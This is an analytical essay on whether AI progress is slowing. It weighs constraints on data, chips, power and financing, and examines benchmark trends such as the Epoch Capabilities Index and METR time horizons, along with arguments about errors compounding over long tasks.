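The first year of the range has arrived, and no developer has reported a training set close to the limit. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, an eighth of the estimated stock. The leading American companies publish no such figures. When the stock runs out depends heavily on what kind of models developers build. The recent shift of compute towards RL probably delays exhaustion, since RL needs much less new text, while training small models on more text brings it forward.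 At the ratio of tokens to parameters that Meta used for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a model with only 160 billion parameters would use up the whole stock, and training it would take less compute than Grok 4 did.

Running out of new text would also be a smaller problem than it sounds. In the refitted version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, limited data adds 0.067 to Chinchilla's loss. At 300 trillion tokens it would add only 0.009, so more text of the same kind would help little. Developers may still want text on subjects that the web covers badly. PBS News (2024) reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google were already racing to secure more data.

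### Repeated, synthetic and self-generated data

The simplest way to stretch a stock of text is to train on it again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues reported about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as new text. Further passes helped less and less, until extra compute no longer reduced the loss. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so repeating text would not add to it.

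Developers can also have a model write new training text, but this carries a risk called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which a small language model was trained on Wikipedia text and then wrote the training set for the next model, and the process was repeated. Each generation lost some of the rarer material, and the later ones wrote nonsense. The damage was minor when 10% of the original text was kept in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that errors kept growing when synthetic data replaced the old data, but stayed limited when it was added to the old data. Developers have no reason to discard their old data, so collapse is more an avoidable mistake than a limit on scaling.

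Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee improvement, though. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained a small model, phi-1, partly on programming textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It solved about half the problems in a standard programming test, more than many much larger models did. But GPT-3.5 was far larger than phi-1, so the experiment showed that a small model can learn cheaply from a more capable one. It was much weaker evidence that the best available model could improve by training on its own output.

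RL gets round this problem where a program can check the answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by trial and reward, without worked examples from people. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model generated every attempt itself, and the checker added information about which were right. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that training on such self-generated experience may overcome a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly". This is plausible for mathematics and programming, but it remains mostly a hope for work that no program can check.

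### Chips and memory

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

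Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic held 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

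Companies also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can generate grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. High demand gives companies money to buy chips, but it also makes it more expensive to use them for a training run that will earn nothing for months.

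Memory is also in short supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that it doesn't sit idle waiting for data. SK Hynix, a leading supplier, said in October 2025 that customers had booked all its production for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. High prices encourage suppliers to build more factories, but these take years. Model designers can respond sooner by making models that need less memory. The memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of an efficient open one.

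### Power and the largest sites

OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, and the largest single sites now have close to that much capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

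*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study from Epoch AI and others, projected that if past growth continued, the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI has put the total for all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts.

The difficulty is getting that much electricity to one place quickly. A company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but the International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. The agency also estimated that grid delays put about a fifth of planned data-centre projects at risk. Companies can get round this mainly by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, or by spreading one training run over several sites. Developers have so far demonstrated the second method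 only in runs smaller than the largest ones.

The largest known AI data center is xAI's Colossus 2, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects no significantly larger site until the second half of 2027, when Meta and others will finish much bigger ones. New models may therefore improve less than usual during 2027 just because these sites aren't ready, and some observers would probably mistake that for a plateau.

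### Who pays

Five companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, fund much of the construction. In January 2026, Wall Street analysts expected AI investment of about $485 billion for the year, and by July they expected about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). The five companies' investment has been growing at about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses has been growing at 23%. At those rates, investment would exceed that cash around the third quarter, The Decoder reported. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after investment in the year to March, compared with about $26 billion a year earlier. A company that invests more than its business brings in has to use its reserves, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

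Investors will supply the difference for as long as they expect a return. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August, about three times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic has grown faster still, and in the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information disagrees, calling capital the main bottleneck and citing projections that imply a total bill of almost $7 trillion by 2030. Few companies have ever grown as quickly as Anthropic, so its success at raising money doesn't show that the whole industry could raise trillions.

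Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts' forecasts rising to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts recently raised their forecast for a single year by half in six months, so their flat forecast after 2027 is a poor guide to what companies will spend, but it is a convenient ceiling for a calculation.

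### How long fivefold growth could last

This projection starts from a one-gigawatt data centre at the end of 2026, close to the largest that exists. Epoch AI estimates that one costs $38 billion to build. The projection assumes that the leading training run uses a whole site, that runs have stopped getting longer, and that computing per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, the cost of the site must then grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). The record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year and the record for power 2.3-fold, so computing per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, power must grow about 3.5-fold a year.

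| End of year | Compute, relative to 2026 | Cost of the site | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | $38 billion | 1 GW |
| 2027 | 5 | $128 billion | 3.5 GW |
| 2028 | 25 | $430 billion | 12 GW |
| 2029 | 125 | $1.4 trillion | 42 GW |

Analysts expect the large technology companies to invest $1.2 trillion each year. Fivefold growth would last until late 2028 if one developer could claim a third of that sum, and until late 2029 if it could claim all of it. Tripling the budget extends growth by only about eleven months, so the end date depends little on the exact ceiling. The leading site would pass 9 gigawatts in the autumn of 2028, well before the 2030 date in the earlier projection, which assumed slower growth.

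Some of these assumptions are generous, since buildings and power equipment don't improve as fast as chips. Others are too strict, since a developer could combine a new site with older ones. If that doubled the available computing power, the developer would gain about seven months. If growth were fourfold instead of fivefold, a third of the $1.2 trillion would last until spring 2029.

Epoch AI's analyses are somewhat more optimistic. In 2024, Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and the "latency wall", a limit on speed set by the time signals take to travel through a model and between chips. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip production. Training runs would reach that size in spring 2029 if they grew fivefold a year from Grok 4. Epoch AI's September 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, again found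 that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Epoch AI is less confident in its more recent analysis of the laboratories' compute. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can't take a larger share of the world's chips, even fourfold growth would require global investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically. This argument about money is better than one that considers separately whether each part of the trend could continue, because it compares the cost with the size of the economy. But it also makes the forecast partly circular, because AI would have to become economically transformative to pay for the scaling that is supposed to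 make it so.

A ceiling on annual spending would slow the growth of compute but not end it. Companies would still add new chips to those they already had, and each year's purchases would be more powerful than the last.

### Getting more from the same chips

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed falls to a third in a year, the same chips can do three times as much. Genewein and colleagues multiply this threefold gain by yearly growth of 1.5 times in computing per dollar and 2.5 times in spending, which gives about 11. They round this down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Estimates of the gain from algorithms differ widely.

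| Yearly gain | Models compared | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Compute needed to reach the same prediction error |
| About 6 times | Recent models, placed on one scale using many benchmarks | Compute needed to reach the same overall ability |
| 16 to 60 times | The most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 | Training compute needed to match a score that an earlier model had reached |

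The threefold figure corresponds to the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. It covers only pre-training, so it leaves out most of what has improved models since 2024. Genewein and colleagues take the sixfold figure from a later study that Ho also led. That study uses benchmark scores, so its figure includes gains from RL and other post-training.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest range. Scher tracked the least training compute a model needed to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. The median rate of improvement was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 60. He called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. Its main limitation is that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, and the small model's total doesn't include the compute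 spent on the large one. The figure is therefore useful for estimating how quickly followers can catch up. For the best models, which can't be trained on the output of a stronger one, three to six times a year is a more reasonable guess.

Algorithmic progress also depends on growing compute. The threefold rate implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Some of the threefold gain therefore comes from scaling, so the rate would fall if scaling slowed.

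Researchers also need chips to find better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each account for about a third of AI's power demand. A shortage of chips or power would therefore slow experiments as well as training runs, unless AI systems learned to choose better experiments.

Effective compute in the largest training runs now grows about 15-fold a year, because compute grows fivefold and better algorithms add a threefold gain. If spending on each new site stopped rising, better chips and the same algorithmic gain would still provide about 4.5-fold growth a year. Scaling laws relate improvement to multiples of compute, so models would improve at a little over half the present pace. If the algorithmic gain also halved to 1.5-fold a year, they would improve at less than a third of the present pace.

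## Whether measured progress has slowed

Since 2024, the best AI models have improved at a steady or rising pace on most broad measures of ability. Those measures consist mainly of tasks whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and programming. For work that depends on judgement, nobody has a record long enough to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing.

### What a plateau would look like

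In a real plateau, several successive models would each use clearly more compute than the one before but barely improve on tests where scores were still well below the maximum. This pattern would have to last longer than the usual gap between leading models and appear on more than one kind of test, since a flat line on a single chart can have other causes.

One common cause of an apparent slowdown is saturation, when models get nearly every question right. For an index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)). θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with an ability of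 −2 answers correctly 12% of the time. Raising its ability in equal steps of 2 raises that to 50%, 88%, 98% and then 99.8%. The scores climb and then level off, even though ability grows at a constant pace. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often saturate within two years of release.

Faulty questions can make benchmark scores level off well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, and in December 2025 the leading models scored between 76% and 81%, according to company figures collected in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had checks that reject correct solutions. If those checks rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score no more than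 about 84%. Scores that stay around 80% are therefore weak evidence that programming ability has stalled.

A gap between releases can also look like a plateau, especially if a company holds a model back. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Anyone tracking only public models would have seen a delay unrelated to the limits of scaling.

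### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by combining the results of more than fifty tests. Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty from the scores of models that took several tests, so it can compare a 2023 model that took easy tests with a 2026 model that took hard ones. According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, and only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Epoch AI also keeps adding harder tests, including seven in mid-2026.

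The table shows some of the record scores in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

| Release | Record holder | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

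Epoch AI found that the record score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took less than 14 months, but would have taken two and a half years at the earlier pace. The size of the acceleration is uncertain because the early trend relies partly on models from before 2023, whose scores Epoch AI considers unreliable.

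A later analysis does not use those models and divides the data by type of language model instead of by date. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, whereas models without long reasoning gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Even the slower group showed no clear plateau. GPT-4.5, which disappointed many users, scored 137.6, about two points above the trend for models of its type.

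To test whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checked how well each predicted the scores of models from the following six months. It ran this test on the ECI, time horizons, and indexes of mathematics and programming results. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Most of the eight curves could only stay straight or bend upwards, but the paired lines could also have fitted a slowdown.

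The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies now train models. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect. But the result fits Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration may be limited to work that is easy to check.

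### Two apparent plateaus on the index

The record has twice stayed flat for months. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points after almost a year. o1 raised the record by 16 points within ten months of February 2024, when an observer had good reason to think that progress had stopped. The Decoder reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

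The record fell behind the trend again in summer 2026, rising by 0.8 points between late April and the start of September, when the trend implied about 5. Fable 5's score was still within the range that Epoch AI considered normal for a new record holder. GPT-6 Astra then reached 167 in September, and Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Epoch AI's earlier trend implied about 168 for a new record in mid-November, with a likely range of 164 to 174, so the latest score is at the upper edge of what steady progress would produce. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds tests. GPT-4's starting score, for example, is 126 in the September data and 122 in Globaia's November version.

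METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a larger acceleration when it examined Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their pace rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the ratio fell to 1.4. The lower figure may be better if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has since caught up.

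The result depends heavily on models that the public can't use. Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The data are much stronger evidence against a slowdown than for a permanent doubling of speed.

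### METR's time horizons

METR also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a person needs, not the time the model runs. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours.

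Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test could cover both GPT-2 and models from 2025, so METR combined three. One has 66 small steps that each take a software developer one to thirty seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

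| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

These figures come from more than one edition of METR's results, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The correction is small compared with the rise from minutes to hours, but it affects estimates of how fast progress has been recently.

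The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR (2026) put it at 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024, before the correction. Globaia gives 129 days from 2023 onwards. At these rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 17-fold and 7-fold a year. Starting from 16 hours, it would reach about one and a half, seven or three working weeks after a year. All three rates are exponential, but they imply very different dates for a model that can do a month's work.

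The shortest estimate of the doubling time is also the least certain, because it is based on the fewest models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. Several much stronger models released over the next six months lowered the estimate. Roughly four months is the most reasonable summary of the period since 2023, but the data don't show whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

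### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% only if it has enough tasks that the model often fails. Its original set had only 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and the version released in January 2026 has 31. Once a model solves most of these long tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the longest of them, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours.

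Adding tasks made the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise. On the original set, the upper end of its uncertainty range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours on the newer set. But METR (2026) reported in February that even the expanded set was nearly saturated, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats Mythos Preview's result as a lower bound. There is no precise higher value after April 2026 because the test couldn't measure one, so its absence isn't evidence of either a plateau or continued doubling.

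On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable results, while models were still weaker where judgement mattered. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at open-ended work, but a first measurement can't show how fast that ability is changing.

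### Hard tests that fell quickly

Some tests were more likely to reveal a slowdown because their designers tried to prevent models from succeeding through memory alone. One of these, ARC-AGI-2, consists of visual puzzles in which a solver must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It belongs to a series begun by Chollet, who regards learning new skills efficiently as the core of intelligence. In the company figures that Buntz collected in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% and a version that reasons for longer scored 45.1%. OpenAI claimed 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which was released less than a month after Gemini 3 Pro.

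ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions. People could solve every game, but the best model at launch scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one test set-up and 99.9% under another.

Both scores came from the same model, but with different harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of earlier play. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, treats as the fair basis for comparing companies. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the material available to it at any moment). These features probably helped Astra keep track of rules it had already worked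 out. Live Science notes that competitors could not use the same software.

The right comparison for a trend across companies is the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, which is already far from a plateau. The higher score better reflects what OpenAI's complete system can do, since tools and other scaffolding count as current methods. In its headline run, Astra also used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. The ARC Prize Foundation still does not consider the result proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

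FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took longer to saturate, about 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, and Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. By June, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Astra scored 97.6% in September, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after the model solved the last remaining problem.

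Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the set between the first and last scores, so those scores are not strictly comparable. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

These results refute the claim that current methods could not pass the tests, but they do not show that more compute alone was responsible. Developers also changed their training methods and had an obvious reason to target such well-known tests.

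### How much the scores prove

Contamination is the most direct reason to distrust a rising score. If a model has seen a test's questions in training, it can recall the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had seen some of the problems, and Epoch AI now rates the test "Flawed". Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. But contamination is a poor explanation for results on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to find out how each game works by playing it, or for solutions to open mathematical problems, which have no published answers.

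A combined index reduces the effect of any one bad test, but it can't remove a bias that most of its tests share. Kearns found a related problem in statistical methods that extract a common ability from many test scores. In results from openly available language models, the main factor these methods extracted seemed to be a proxy for model size. The ECI does more than rank models by size, since it gives Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters 116.3 and the much larger but older Falcon 180B only 111.7. It is still unclear whether the ECI measures general ability or mainly skill at the kinds of task that testers can grade.

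Measuring horizons at a 50% success rate also makes models seem more dependable than they are. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. If the 80% horizon doubled every 129 days, it would take more than 14 months to reach 4 hours 49 minutes. This gap is a serious objection to claims about what a model can do unsupervised, but it is a weaker argument for a plateau, because a higher threshold lowers every point on the trend and need not change its slope.

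Rising costs bear more directly on whether gains will continue. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running a set of ten tests cost $9,940 with Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 with Claude Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. On the ECI, Fable 5 was 4.7 points ahead, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the cost of a fixed level of performance halves in about four or five months. The same improvement would therefore probably have become available at the old price a few months later, so the doubled cost isn't a sign that improvement has stopped.

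Evidence from real work is the hardest for optimists to dismiss. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own offices. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His comparison covers only a few months and uses little or no data from Anthropic, but if the pattern lasts, benchmark progress will translate into useful work more slowly than the headline trend suggests.

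Revenue growth, by contrast, has sped up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers evidently value the products, but revenue can also rise even if the models don't improve, as more people learn to use existing ones.

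### Which plateau predictions failed

Language models as a whole have kept improving, contrary to a common belief in late 2024 that their progress was running out. Since o1, the ECI record has risen by at least 20 points, time horizons have grown from under an hour to at least 16 hours, and models have come close to top scores on tests they used to fail almost completely. Ord's expectation that progress would slow a little in 2026 also looks wrong on these measures. The ECI record rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, close to its usual pace, and then jumped in the autumn. His forecast of appreciable slowing from 2027 is still untested.

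Some optimistic predictions failed too. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for models reaching an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, through much more RL and larger training runs. GPT-5 reached less than half of that. He noted that even training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after GPT-5.

Sutskever's claim that gains from pre-training had plateaued is much harder to test. The record for models without long reasoning rose by 8.8 points in the nine months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, faster than its average pace, which is evidence against a complete halt. But those models also benefited from better training after the pre-training stage. The series ends with GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI classes every later model as a reasoning model. Companies don't publish separate results for pre-training, so gains from it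 could have slowed sharply since then while RL and longer reasoning kept the combined scores rising.

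## Whether language models lack something that scale cannot supply

Critics who accept that scores keep rising still say language models lack things such as reliability over long tasks, a grasp of how the world works and the ability to learn on the job. They don't always say whether scaling can never close these gaps, hasn't closed them yet, or would need too much data or compute to do so. In the first case, spending more on scaling to close them would be pointless. In the second, the next few models may close them, and in the third, better methods may reduce the data or compute needed.

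### Whether errors must accumulate

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token then becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that this dooms such models. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

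With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success falls below half at 69 steps. It is 37% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is over whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and errors cannot be repaired. LeCun stated the independence assumption explicitly on a slide he showed at New York University, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

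The assumption that errors are permanent fails when a model can correct its own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error the model can still fix, or failed for good. Suppose each step of a clean run has a 1% chance of introducing an error. While the error remains, each further step has a 45% chance of repairing it and a 5% chance of making it irreversible. The model then repairs nine errors in ten, and the chance that the run has not failed for good is 91% after 100 steps and 61% after 500.

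Other changes to the assumptions matter just as much, and one of them makes the outlook worse.

| Assumption | Not failed after 100 steps | Not failed after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, every error fatal | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% error rate, nine errors in ten repaired | 91% | 61% |
| 1% error rate, but only 9% of steps matter | 91% | 64% |
| Error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.01 points a step, every error fatal | 22% | Practically zero |

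The third row follows *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. The rest are mostly grammar and repetition, where an error does little harm. This slows the decay but leaves it exponential, because if 9% of tokens are crucial, a text ten times as long still has ten times as many crucial tokens to get wrong. Escaping exponential decay also requires the number of crucial tokens to grow more slowly than the text. The paper offers that as a hypothesis and describes itself as a synthesis rather than a derivation.

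### How errors behave in practice

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors accumulate on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

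The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on later turns. The effect was no weaker in larger models, which is evidence for a version of the sceptics' claim. The results also fit the idea that a network trained to continue text will continue a series of mistakes.

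Earlier mistakes did not cause later ones in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could make in a single turn while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, DeepSeek's R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and never corrected, it could have made at most about one error in every 9,800 additions.

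LeCun's formula can also support optimism. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it extends the longest task the model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

The evidence from agents that carry out realistic tasks is less encouraging. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 2,518 recorded runs found that agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 runs by ten models and found that some did worse on long tasks than they would have if their errors were independent. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have completed 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed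 only 22%. This is probably because an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to keep acting on it. The strongest models in the study completed at least 79% of the longest tasks, so this weakness varies widely between models.

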